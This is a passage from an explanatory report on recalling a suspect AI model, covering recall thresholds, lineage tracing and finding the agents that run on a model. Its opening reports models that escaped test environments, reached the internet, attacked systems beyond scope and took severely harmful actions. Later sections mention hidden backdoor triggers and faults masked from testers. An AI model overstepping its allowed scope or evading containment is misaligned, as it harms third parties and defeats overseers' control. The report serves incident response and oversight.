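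By the end of August, the diagnosis had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed and wrote that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed.

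Replays were a large part of the reason. Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited what the models saw:

- The research model stopped its attack within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the restraint in the original run was probably luck. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, it never stopped.
- Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that it might be real (from about 11% to 88% at one point), but it went on at about the same rate. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.
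- A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier.

The researchers also changed the model and kept the task the same. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That difference comes from the models, so replacing the model would have made the harm less likely. The open connection was also a cause, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

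These replays have limits. Most began partway through a run, so a model may simply have continued what it was already doing. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic stopped the evaluations but did not recall the models. At the end of August, some outside partners still had access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. That is defensible if the open connection was the main cause, but harder to defend given the September findings, in which Mythos 5 appeared to be an outlier for poor behaviour.

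### When to declare

A team rarely knows for certain that the model is at fault when it must decide whether to declare a recall. A workable rule is to declare one when the probability that the model is at fault, multiplied by the harm from delay if it is, exceeds the harm from a needless recall. Strictly, the harm from a needless recall should be multiplied by the probability that the model is sound, since the recall is needless only in that case. The simpler rule sets a slightly higher threshold for declaring a recall, but the two nearly agree when the probability of fault is small.

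The company with fourteen agents makes 10,000 calls a day to models that may alter account numbers. If the fault is real and appears once in a thousand calls, it alters ten numbers a day. If one in five of these leads to a lost payment of $5,000, delay costs $10,000 a day. Suspending all fourteen agents and doing their work by hand costs $4,000 a day. A recall is therefore justified under the simple rule once the probability of a fault passes 40%, and under the strict version once it passes 29%.

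The team puts the probability that the model is the cause at 20%, because the advisory concerns the original model and nobody has tested the fine-tuned versions. That is too low for a full recall, but the company could remove the agents' access to the payment system. This would cost $1,000 a day and, if the model is the cause, prevent $6,000 of the daily loss. It is worth doing at any probability above 17%, so the team does it at once and starts replaying cases.

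If 1,000 replays show no errors, the probability that the model is the cause falls from 20% to about 8%, and the company can restore the agents' access under the same rule. If one replay alters an account number and the substitutions point to the model, the probability is close to 100%. Suspending the agents as well would then prevent another $4,000 in losses a day at an extra cost of $3,000, so the company should declare a full recall.

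The inputs are guesses, and the harm from delay is usually the hardest to estimate. Meghnagi and colleagues advise rating an incident by what the system could have reached as well as what it did. An agent that can read invoices and one that can pay them should therefore have different thresholds, even if they run on the same model.

### Who decides, and what to approve in advance

One named person should be able to declare a recall at any hour without first calling a meeting of the owners of every affected agent. The owners know what a shutdown would interrupt and should advise, but if each had a veto, any one of them could keep the suspect model running. The person with this authority should not have a deadline that depends on the model.

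An organisation can approve in advance measures that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as removing an agent's write access, pausing an evaluation or blocking one artifact at the gateway. It can also approve some automatic measures. After the July incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Senior staff should decide whether to take measures that are hard to undo, such as deleting weights, and whether to stop agents whose work the organisation needs to keep running.

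Advance approval works best with triggers that staff can recognise before they know the cause. OpenAI's planned list of triggers includes attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security controls. Its 30-minute rule for severe alerts is another example of advance approval.

### Acting on weak evidence

The main reason to act early is that AI agents work quickly. According to a forensic analysis by Hugging Face, reported by The Decoder, the AI agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. A team that waits a day for better evidence may have thousands more actions to check. People also dismiss warnings too readily. Anthropic found that human reviewers had rejected some correct flags on faulty training environments as false positives, and OpenAI's staff let a run continue in June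 after an alert.

Anthropic's response in July is an example of acting early. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and identified the three incidents a day later. If the suspicion had proved false, Anthropic would have lost about a day of testing.

But early action can have serious downsides. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Staff who see frequent false alarms learn to ignore the next one, and a hurried replacement may be worse than the suspected model. CrowdStrike found that newer models and reasoning models write more secure code on average, so a company that hastily replaced R1 with an older model might have gotten more vulnerable code on ordinary tasks.

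The case for acting on weak evidence is strong when the measure is reversible and the agent can do serious damage, but much weaker when the measure is a full recall of a model that many services depend on. A sensible compromise is to restrict the agents immediately and set a deadline, perhaps 24 hours, for deciding whether to go further. If the deadline passes without a decision, the restrictions should stay in place.

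## Finding every copy and descendant of the model

After declaring a recall, a company needs a list of every stored model that may have the fault. Searching for the suspect model's name would return too many models, and searching for its hash would return too few.

Several releases, sizes and variants of a model can share a name, and the fault may be in only one of them. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) warn that organisations reuse and abbreviate model names, so a name should never be the only identifier. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) traced the documents behind 26 code-writing models and found that shared documents can lead to evidence being attributed to the wrong model or version. A reassuring test result may therefore belong to a different model or version from the one under investigation.

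Searching by hash misses too many copies, because even converting a file to another format changes its hash. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a tool that traces models through their weights, compared Mistral-7B with a copy quantized to about 4 bits per weight. The cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.998, versus 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Anyone who distrusts the original should also distrust the copy, even though its hash is different.

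### Lineage as a graph

Lineage forms a directed graph. Each artifact is a point, an arrow runs from each parent to its child, and the arrow's label gives the method that produced the child. A merged model has several parents. A distilled model should have one arrow from the model whose weights it started with and another from its teacher, the model whose outputs it learned from.

To find all descendants, a team follows the arrows outward:

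1. Start a list of affected models with the suspect artifact and every file that has the same hash.
2. Take a model from the list that nobody has looked up yet, and find every model whose record names it as a parent or teacher.
3. Add those that are not already on the list, noting the method.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing on the list remains to look up.
5. Put every stored model whose origin is unknown on a second list, for inspection.

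A computer can search an inventory for every copy and descendant of a model in moments, even for thousands of models. It is harder to keep an inventory that includes idle files, such as the checkpoint that OpenAI found six days late.

The fault may also be older than the model in which it was first noticed. If a fine-tuned model misbehaves, the team should test its parent, then the parent's parent, and trace descendants from the oldest model that has the fault. Otherwise it will miss that model's other branches.

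### A worked example

Suppose the company with forty agents has ten artifacts in storage, and A is the downloadable model that sometimes changes account numbers.

| Artifact | What it is | Recorded parent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Downloaded base model, the suspect | None |
| B | A, quantized for tests on laptops | A |
| C | A, fine-tuned to answer letters | A |
| D | A, fine-tuned to check invoices | A |
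| E | A, fine-tuned to write code | A |
| F | C with an adapter for complaints | C |
| G | D, quantized as a spare for busy days | D |
| H | Merge of C and E, an abandoned experiment | C and E |
| J | Small model downloaded from another developer | None |
| K | J, trained further on D's answers | J |

The search first finds B, C, D and E, then F, G and H, then nothing more. It reaches H twice, through C and through E, but lists it once.

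The search misses K, which the company distilled from D. K's record shows where its weights came from but not which model wrote its training examples. Because the record looks complete, K goes on neither list. A half-filled record can therefore be more dangerous than an empty one. J, for example, has no recorded parent, so it goes on the second list, and a person can then confirm that it is unrelated to A.

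When a link is missing from the company's records, the search also misses every descendant beyond it. If each link has probability r of being recorded, independently of the others, the search finds a descendant k generations away with probability rᵏ. With r = 0.9, the probability is 0.9 for a child of A, 0.81 for a grandchild, and about 0.73 for a third-generation descendant. To find third-generation descendants 95% of the time, the company would have to record more than 98% of its links.

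In the example, A has eight descendants, counting K. With a 0.9 chance for each link, the search finds seven on average but all eight only 47% of the time. H is the easiest grandchild to find (96%) because two routes lead to it. Real gaps are unlikely to be independent. One careless team may account for most of them, leaving its chains largely missing while other teams' are intact.

### What the G7 asks for

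In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an SBOM for AI. There are about fifty, and four of them are directly useful for tracing a model:

- a hash of the weights, the model file or a related artifact, which the author may give as "unknown" if they have no access to the file;
- at least one identifier that software can look up in a database;
- a dependency relationship, which can state that one component includes another or is "largely derived from" it;
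- a model description covering capabilities, limitations and lineage, for example the model's predecessor and any known derivatives.

The "derived from" relationship is the most useful of these for a recall, because software can follow it from one component to the next. But the working group does not ask for the parent's hash or for a separate entry giving the method of derivation. Lineage has no field of its own and goes in the description, along with everything else a developer might say about the model. The hash may cover the weights or some other file, so two organisations can list different hashes for the same model. No element covers where each copy is stored or whether a machine has loaded it, which a recall team also needs to know. The working group considered adding a system's level of autonomy, which would have helped a team decide which agents to stop first, but left it out.

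All the elements are voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson argue that an optional list cannot serve as a baseline, and they propose a shorter list with its own field for lineage. They call lineage critical for tracing new risks but concede that it is hard to record precisely after a model has been merged or extensively retrained. They also note that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so customers of the most widely used models may never see this information.

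CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency and its foreign partners issued in July for software in general, is weaker at identifying a model's parent. It defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. A fine-tuned model with its own full set of weights runs without its parent, so its SBOM can satisfy the definition without naming the parent. CISA expects recipients to be able to conclude that a vulnerability does not affect them if the vulnerable component is not listed, but that conclusion is unsafe for AI models, whose parents may be unlisted. CISA also requires SBOM authors to say whether a missing entry is unknown to them or deliberately withheld, which helps in a recall because a customer can press the supplier for a withheld parent.

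### How complete the records are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman tested what information public records provide in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (July 2026). They started with a snapshot of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then used an open-source tool from the security organisation OWASP to generate a bill of materials for each model and score it out of 100.

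The mean score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. The required structural fields were always present, and basic identity fields were 82% complete on average. External references averaged 68%, metadata 40%, and the AI-specific information that developers put in a model card (the page describing a published model) 20%. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained meaningful information. This is a problem for the G7's approach, which puts lineage in the description.

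Erfan and colleagues collected base-model information from Hugging Face but report no result for it. The fields they score include neither a base model nor a hash of the weights, so a model could get full marks even if a recall team had no way to trace it.

The scores also partly reflect the tool's limitations. Several fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 files, which suggests the tool does not fill them in. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the tool listed a model's energy consumption as missing, although the developer's technical paper reports it.

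Hugging Face has a metadata field for a model's parent, or base model, but publishers may leave it blank and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site list no parent. Some of those models have none, so the share that omit a parent is smaller.

Even when a model's parent is known, the method used to derive the model is often unknown. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examines 317,133 language models and reports that more than half of the entries for licence and derivation method were empty. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from configuration files and tags, which raised the number of chains with traceable methods from 31,795 to 131,788. Because the added entries are predictions, they are better for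 deciding which models to check first than for ruling a model out.

A plain text search of model cards can identify some missing base models. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used 2,055 test cases without the base-model field and searched the rest of each model card for model names. The names found included the correct base model in 54.3% of cases.

Some publishers may also hide a model's origin. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. If Alibaba recalled Qwen2.5-14B, a company running Pangu would have to decide whether to believe Huawei or the anonymous group.

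### Inferring lineage from weights and behaviour

When records are missing or doubtful, a team can compare the models directly. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a descendant's weights still resemble its parent's. The modelDNA tool samples weights at matching positions in two models and compares them, along with three other statistical signals. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full model's 15 gigabytes or so.

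Other tests need only the model's answers, so they also work on a model behind an API. One compares how often two models choose the same next word, using unrelated models as controls. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran it on their own collection of models in *Witness Overlap*. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models rarely do. If the suspect makes the same mistakes, the two are probably related. The tester needs the source model's internal scores for each answer but only ordinary access to the suspect, so a customer could use this test to check whether an openly available model is behind an alias.

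| Test | Access to the suspect | Related pairs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison, Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| Next-word agreement, run by Li and colleagues | Answers | 146 of 160 | 1 of 2,400 |
| Shared mistakes, Zhang and colleagues | Answers | 87.8% | 1% |

A "no match" result does not rule out that a model is a copy or descendant. The perfect score in the first row comes from only 13 cases, so the true miss rate could still be about 20%. The tool also failed on two harder cases that its developers left out of the count. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, a model made by expanding a 32-layer parent to 48 layers, and it returned no result for a copy quantized in a format it cannot unpack.

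Bin Adil and Aamir set a high threshold because they regard a false accusation as the worst error their tool can make. A recall team should set a lower one, because it loses little by inspecting an unrelated model, while a missed descendant stays in service. The lower threshold is practical for a company's own storage, where a 1% false-alarm rate among 200 unrelated models would produce two extra inspections. The same rate would produce about 29,000 across the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face.

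A test of relatedness does not show which model came first. If the fault began in invoice model D, the test will flag its quantized copy G, but also its parent A and its siblings C and E, which may be sound. Li and colleagues work out which model came first by adding a third model from the same family to the comparison. Two models fine-tuned separately from one parent usually move away from it in nearly unrelated directions. Measured from one of the children, however, the parent and the sibling lie in similar directions, because the path to the sibling leads back towards the parent.

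Let ρ be the cosine between the two children's changes, and λ the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the second's. Seen from the parent, the cosine between the directions to the two children is ρ. Seen from the first child, the cosine between the directions to the parent and the sibling is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

If the changes are unrelated and equal in size (ρ = 0, λ = 1), the cosine is 0 from the parent and about 0.71 from the child. The test therefore identifies the model with the lower value as the parent. On 176 checkpoints from 16 families, 95.3% of its decisions matched the publishers' own declarations. The rule fails when ρ is greater than λ/2, which can happen when two children learned from very similar data or when one changed much less than the other. Distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings is harder, and the method's balanced accuracy on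 that task was 82.4%.

A merged model has several parents, so tracing it requires a method that can return more than one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that returns a set of likely relatives. With two true relatives among 50 candidates, it achieved 96% coverage with an average set of 2.1 models. The modelDNA tool can also estimate the proportions of a merge, because most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights. For one merge of three models, its estimates came within 0.011 of the published proportions. But someone has to supply the candidate parents, and if the true parent is missing, the estimates describe older ancestors instead.

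Comparing weights cannot link a distilled model to its teacher, because the two need not share any weights. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares answers instead. For all 19 distilled models it tested, the method picked the true teacher from four candidates significantly more often than chance. In the company's case, the method could help confirm that K learned from D, but only if someone thought to include D among the candidates.

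### Which descendants inherit the fault

A descendant of a faulty model does not necessarily have the fault. The likelihood depends on how the descendant was made.

| Method | What passes to the descendant | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or changing the file format | The same weights, apart from any rounding | Recall it with the original |
| Quantization | Nearly the same weights | Recall it with the original |
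| Adding an adapter | All the original weights, plus a few new ones | Recall it unless tests clear the combination |
| Fine-tuning | Most of the weights' values, slightly changed | Recall it unless tests clear it |
| Merging | A share of each parent | Recall it unless tests clear it |
| Distillation | Whatever the student learned from the teacher's answers | Check its training data, and test it |

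Quantization could change how often a fault appears, or reveal one that the original rarely shows, so testing the full-precision model does not rule out a fault in the quantized copy. An adapter may suppress a fault without removing it from the underlying weights, so the fault can return if someone later runs the model without the adapter.

Fine-tuning can leave a model almost unchanged. modelDNA classified one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 as a quantized copy because its cosine similarity to its parent was 0.9998. A model's mistakes can also survive fine-tuning. On 40 of the questions that Zhang and colleagues selected, the fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer as its base model 39 times, while an unrelated model did so 10 times. They had chosen wrong answers that were firmly fixed in the base model, so a weaker fault might not survive as well. On 40 random questions, the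 fine-tuned model matched the base model 32 times and the unrelated model matched it 21 times.

Further training can also hide a fault from testers, as *Conditional misalignment* showed, so a descendant that passes a general safety test may still have the fault.

Distilled models can also inherit habits. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) planted a watermark, a hidden preference for certain words in certain contexts, in two teacher models and trained students on their text. A detector found the watermark in 79% of one student's texts and 81% of the other's, compared with about 1.4% for students of unmarked teachers. A watermark affects much of a model's text, so a fault that appears in one answer in a thousand may not pass on as easily. But CrowdStrike also found its DeepSeek-R1 pattern in a distilled model.

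A team can reasonably clear a descendant that doesn't reproduce the suspect model's fault in testing. The team should run the test on the suspect first, because a test that misses the fault there can't clear the descendant. It should then run the same cases on the descendant, with the prompts and harness that the descendant uses in production.

Suppose model A alters an account number in 12 of 4,000 replays, or 0.3%, and model D was fine-tuned from A. If D completes about 1,000 replays without altering a number, we can rule out a rate that high in D with 95% confidence. But fine-tuning may have cut the rate to a tenth of that without removing the fault, and ruling out the lower rate takes about 10,000 replays with no alterations.

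If the fault depends on a trigger that nobody has identified, as is usual with a suspected backdoor, no number of clean replays can show that a descendant is free of it. The descendant should then come out of service with its parent, unless the team can show that the two are unrelated.

### Copies out of reach

A developer that publishes its weights can take down the download page, but it cannot retrieve or switch off the copies others have made, many of which are on pages it does not control. The 269 models with the highest score in the study by Erfan and colleagues were mostly models from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, along with redistributed and quantized versions of them.

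Recalling open weights depends on notifying users. CISA describes standard formats for security advisories, which producers use to tell users that a component is vulnerable and a fix is on the way. Users with a bill of materials can then check whether they have that component. An advisory for a model should list its known descendants and the hash of every file the developer released, including quantized versions. It should also describe the fault and include a test that reproduces it, so that people who have fine-tuned the model can check their own versions. If the test would show attackers how to trigger the fault, the developer may have to share the test privately.

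The developer can also look for services that still run the model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that checks whether a model's text depends statistically on the random order in which the developer's training examples appeared. If it does, the model probably derives from the developer's. The test controls the false positive rate, which limits the risk of wrongly accusing another company of running the faulty model. After a positive result, the developer can ask the company to stop running the model, but the company decides whether to comply.

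Deleting the download page can make the recall harder if the hashes and the model card disappear with it. The developer should remove the weights but leave the page up, with the warning at the top, so that anyone who finds an old copy can identify it.

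## Finding every agent that runs on the model

Once a team has a list of affected artifacts, it has to find the agents that run on them. Agents rarely load a model's files themselves. They send requests to an endpoint, so the search goes through the endpoints:

1. For each affected artifact, list every endpoint that serves it or has served it since the fault could have begun.
2. For each endpoint, list every agent that has called it in that time.
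3. For each agent, look up the owner, the credentials it uses and the tools it can reach.

In the company with forty agents, the result might look like this:

| Endpoint | Artifacts behind it | Agents | Owner | Most dangerous access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | C, and F for complaints | 6 | Customer service | Sending email to customers |
| Invoices | D, and G on busy days | 3 | Finance | Changing payment records |
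| Code | E | 5 | Engineering | Merging code into products |

The search finds all fourteen agents. If only G had the fault, the three invoice agents would be affected only on busy days, and the team would need to know which days those were. B, the copy for laptops, has no row because it serves no shared endpoint. If an employee has built an agent on B, the team will have to search the laptops to find it.

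The search also has to cover agents that used to run on the model. An agent that moved to a sound model last week no longer needs suspending, but someone still has to check the work it did before the move.

### What a registry has to record

An agent registry is an organisation's list of its agents. A team can do the whole search in one query if each entry has these fields:

| Field | Use in a recall |
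|---|---|
| A permanent agent ID, the same in the logs and the identity system | Matching records from different systems |
| The endpoint and the hash of each artifact behind it, or the exact model ID if a vendor hosts the model | Getting from the affected artifacts to the agent |
| Start and end dates of each binding | Finding agents that used the artifact earlier |
| Every other model the agent may use | Finding agents that use the suspect only some of the time |
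| Harness and harness version | Limiting the recall to the harnesses in which the fault appears |
| Owner and a deputy | Reaching someone who knows what a shutdown would interrupt |
| Credentials, tools and data access | Deciding which agents to restrict first |
| Date the agent last ran | Separating live agents from retired ones |

A registry with one model name per agent is enough for agents that always use the same model. Many agents now use several.

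### Aliases and other names

An alias and a fixed model ID can look the same. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` always refers to one fixed set of weights, but `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated version of that model. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, so for a call made during that week, you can't tell from the date alone which version responded.

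The same alias can also mean different models on different platforms. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, lists `opus` as Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for running AI models. Updating Claude Code can even replace a fixed ID with an alias. For some users, an update replaced `claude-fable-5` in their personal settings with `fable`, which pointed to Fable 5.1. Reopening an old session usually restores the model it was using when it was saved, so a suspect model can come back into use even after the alias points to a different model.

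One model may also have several names. On Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Fable 5 is listed as `anthropic.claude-fable-5` and under three more IDs that begin with `us.`, `eu.` and `global.`. The file-storage company Box calls it `aws__claude_fable_5`, according to Box's *AWS Claude Fable 5*. A text search for "fable-5" would miss Box's name, which uses underscores, and would wrongly return `claude-fable-5-1`, a different model. On Foundry, customers call a model by the name of their deployment, which might not include the model's name. The team therefore needs a list of every name for each affected model, with the dates on which each alias pointed to it.

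### Routers, fallbacks and sub-agents

A router chooses a model for each request. The one in Microsoft Foundry estimates how difficult a prompt is and picks a model from a pool. Microsoft replaces retired models in the pool without any action from the customer, and adds new models to the current router version without changing its version number. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that customers accept these changes as they arrive by default. Customers can restrict the router to models they have approved.

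When an agent sits behind a router, any model in the router's pool may answer a given request. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, and Microsoft advises customers to log that name. The team should search the full log, because a sample can easily miss a model that the router seldom picks.

Fallbacks cause a similar problem. Several Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and customers can have the API retry it on another model. *Refusals and fallback* describes a default setting in which Anthropic picks the second model, but the company does not publish its choices for each model. A customer using the default therefore cannot tell from its own settings which agents might reach a suspect model. It can avoid this by naming up to three fallback models itself.

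After a fallback, the API may send the rest of the conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Each response includes the name of the model that answered, but a gateway that records only the opening message of a streamed answer can log the wrong one. If the first model declines partway through, the opening message contains the first model's name, and the second model's name comes later in the stream. In the Claude apps, Anthropic turns fallback on by default, and the conversation then stays on the second model unless the user switches back.

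Gateways can also change models for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Okta, which sells identity management software, the widely used gateway program LiteLLM can switch to a second model when the first is unavailable or has reached its usage limit. A recall could trigger this switch if dozens of agents move to the same replacement at once and exceed its limit. A gateway that lists the suspect model as its second choice will then send some of those agents back to it.

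Agents may also start other agents at run time, and these sub-agents can run on different models. In Claude Code, a sub-agent may use the main session's current model, a model named in its own definition, or one chosen through a separate setting for sub-agents. The `opusplan` alias uses an Opus model to plan a task and a Sonnet model to carry it out. Since a sub-agent may exist for only a few minutes, registering each one is impractical. The parent's entry should list the models its sub-agents may use, and the gateway should log the parent's ID with every call.

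### Purchased software and unregistered agents

A company may depend on a suspect model through software it has bought. When an employee uses Box's AI features, the request goes from Box to the model's host, so it never passes through the employer's gateway. Box publishes the names of the models it offers, but a customer of a vendor that doesn't publish them has to ask. The customer should also ask about fallback models, preferably when signing the contract rather than during a recall.

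Employees also build agents without registering them. According to Okta, developers repeatedly connect agents directly to production systems with long-lived access tokens and service accounts (accounts meant for software). Security software can find some of these agents. A Microsoft tool, still in preview, looks for agents on employees' computers, but it detects only supported agents on devices the organisation has enrolled.

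Surveys suggest that few organisations have a full inventory. The Paypers reported on a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, in which 82% of organisations had AI agents they did not know about. At most 18% therefore had a complete inventory, and probably fewer, because some organisations that reported no unknown agents may not have looked. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 750 respondents and found that 17.6% of organisations did not know whether their employees were using unapproved generative AI tools, up from 6.3% in 2025. Token Security commissioned the first survey and AvePoint the second, and both companies sell products that help organisations control AI, so neither survey is fully independent.

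### What an API customer cannot see

The company's other 26 agents use a vendor's model. If that model becomes the suspect, the company can look up which agents call it, but it cannot check which model the vendor is actually running. It sends a model name with each request and gets back a name without a hash. If the vendor says it has replaced the faulty model, the company has to take the vendor's word for it.

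A change in behaviour is weak evidence that the model has changed. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for each model ID but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks each word. It warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Some changes are deliberate and hidden. Fable 5 launched with safeguards that altered its answers, without notice, when Anthropic suspected that someone was using them to train another model. In June, WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised after researchers objected, and had made such requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

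Customers who buy access through a reseller can be even less sure which model they are using. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. The researchers audited three of these services, and some endpoints gave answers that suggested a different model from the one advertised. A customer of such a service could be running a recalled model under another model's name.

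Researchers have developed several tests for this kind of substitution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model on the tester's own machine. The test can detect quantized and fine-tuned versions as well as different models. But the tester needs the genuine weights, which rules out most commercial models.

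*KBF* (2026) avoids this requirement by comparing a reseller's API with the developer's official one, using the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but with so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. The method treats the developer's API as the reference, so it cannot show whether the developer has changed the model.

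A provider that substitutes another model for the advertised one can make this harder to detect by sending it only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect this by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. Partial substitution adds a few answers that stand out, whereas an honest provider's settings, such as a default system prompt, tend to shift all the answers a little.

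All these tests have limits against a provider trying to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concluded that no software-based method worked reliably against a determined adversary. It favoured trusted execution environments (protected hardware that can certify which code and weights a server has loaded), along with a way for customers to check the weights' hashes. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an audit based on cryptographic proofs that the provider ran the model correctly. Either approach would give customers much better evidence, but only if the provider takes part.

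Most of this research is about providers that cheat to save money. In a recall, a more likely problem is that an honest vendor has not finished withdrawing the model, for example because servers in one region still run it. The customer should ask for written confirmation of which versions the vendor has withdrawn, when and in which regions, and whether any router or fallback can still reach them. It can then check the answer with the tests.

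### Registries, logs and identity systems

An organisation can build its list of agents from a registry, gateway logs or its identity system, which manages accounts and their permissions.

A registry is usually the best source for an agent's purpose and owner, but people have to keep it up to date, and an entry may describe the agent as its developer planned it a year ago. Gateway logs are better evidence of which models an agent used. But they miss calls that bypass the gateway, and agents that share an access key may appear in them as one. An identity system that gives each agent its own account can show what the agent is allowed to access and when it was last active. Google Cloud, for example, has a tool that shows when a service account last called a Google service. However, an agent that uses an employee's account will not appear as an agent.

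A recall team should combine all three, because an agent missing from one may appear in another. It should also consider whether the gateway has been compromised. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a software gateway for AI models, that stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them.

Among the main products of 2026, Microsoft's agent inventory in its Defender security software comes closest to supporting the search. The preview version lets security teams filter agents by model. According to Microsoft's documentation, the underlying table also lists each agent's owners, permissions, tools, endpoints, connected agents and account. It keeps several snapshots of each agent, so a team can look for agents that used the suspect model earlier. The team would have to change Microsoft's sample query to do this, because it returns only the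 latest snapshot.

However, the table has a single text field for the model, with no hash. Its version field gives the version of the agent, not the model. A team could find every agent whose entry names a certain model, but could not tell apart two artifacts with the same name. According to Microsoft, its separate agent registration record, which is in beta, covers owners and accounts but has no model field.

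Google Cloud's Agent Registry has no model field either. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, lists fields for the agent's framework, its account and the resource that hosts it. Users can also bind an agent to an endpoint, and software can look up these bindings by endpoint, according to *Package google.cloud.agentregistry.v1alpha*. If every agent were bound to its model's endpoint, the second step of the search would take one request. But the bindings exist to set up authentication, so many agents may have none. The registry automatically adds only supported agents in its own Google Cloud project. Someone has to add the rest by hand, including those on the company's own machines, according to *Register agents*.

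AWS's *Concepts and terminology* explains that an agent's record in the AWS Agent Registry holds an agent card, a standard description of what the agent can do and how to reach it. The standard card has no field for the model, according to the field list that Google Cloud publishes. An organisation could record the model in a custom entry, but a recall team would still have difficulty finding every match, because the registry's search suits a developer who wants one useful agent. AWS's *Search for registry records* describes a search that ranks entries by relevance, returns at most 20, and can filter only by name, record type and version. It also leaves out entries marked as deprecated, although those agents may still be running.

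Identity products are stronger on ownership and access. Okta assigns a human owner to every agent it manages. SailPoint imports details of agents from Microsoft Foundry, including the model's name, the tools and the account. SailPoint's *Microsoft Foundry Agent* warns that the "created by" field names the creator of the parent project, who may not be the agent's owner. Responders who rely on that field could lose time calling the wrong person.

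In Microsoft's identity system, Entra, many agents can share a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials, and permissions granted to it also apply to the agents made from it. A team tracing one agent's access therefore has to check the blueprint and find the other agents that depend on it. Microsoft notes that some agents in its registry have no agent identity in Entra, so the team has to check both systems.

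None of these products has a standard field for an artifact's hash, so an organisation that hosts its own models will have to keep its own record of which artifacts each endpoint has served.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

Suppose a larger company lists 180 agents in its registry and finds 150 in its gateway logs, and 120 appear in both.

| | In the logs | Not in the logs |
|---|---|---|
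| In the registry | 120 | 60 |
| Not in the registry | 30 | Unknown |

The company knows of 120 + 60 + 30 = 210 agents. It can estimate the unknown number with capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. Of the 150 agents in the logs, 120 are also in the registry, or 80%. If the registry covers 80% of all agents, the total is 180 / 0.8 = 225, so about 15 are missing from both sources. In general, if the two sources list n₁ and n₂ agents and share m, the estimate is

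N = n₁n₂ / m.

The estimated total of 225 agents could be off by about 10 in either direction through chance alone. If 42 of the 210 known agents, or one in five, run on the suspect model, the company should expect about three of the 15 missing agents to run on it too.

The formula assumes that an agent's presence in one source does not affect its chance of being in the other. But a developer who skips the registry may also skip the gateway and call the provider directly. Suppose the company has another 40 agents that employees run on their laptops with personal access keys. Neither source includes them, so the three counts and the estimate of 225 stay the same, but the true total is 265.

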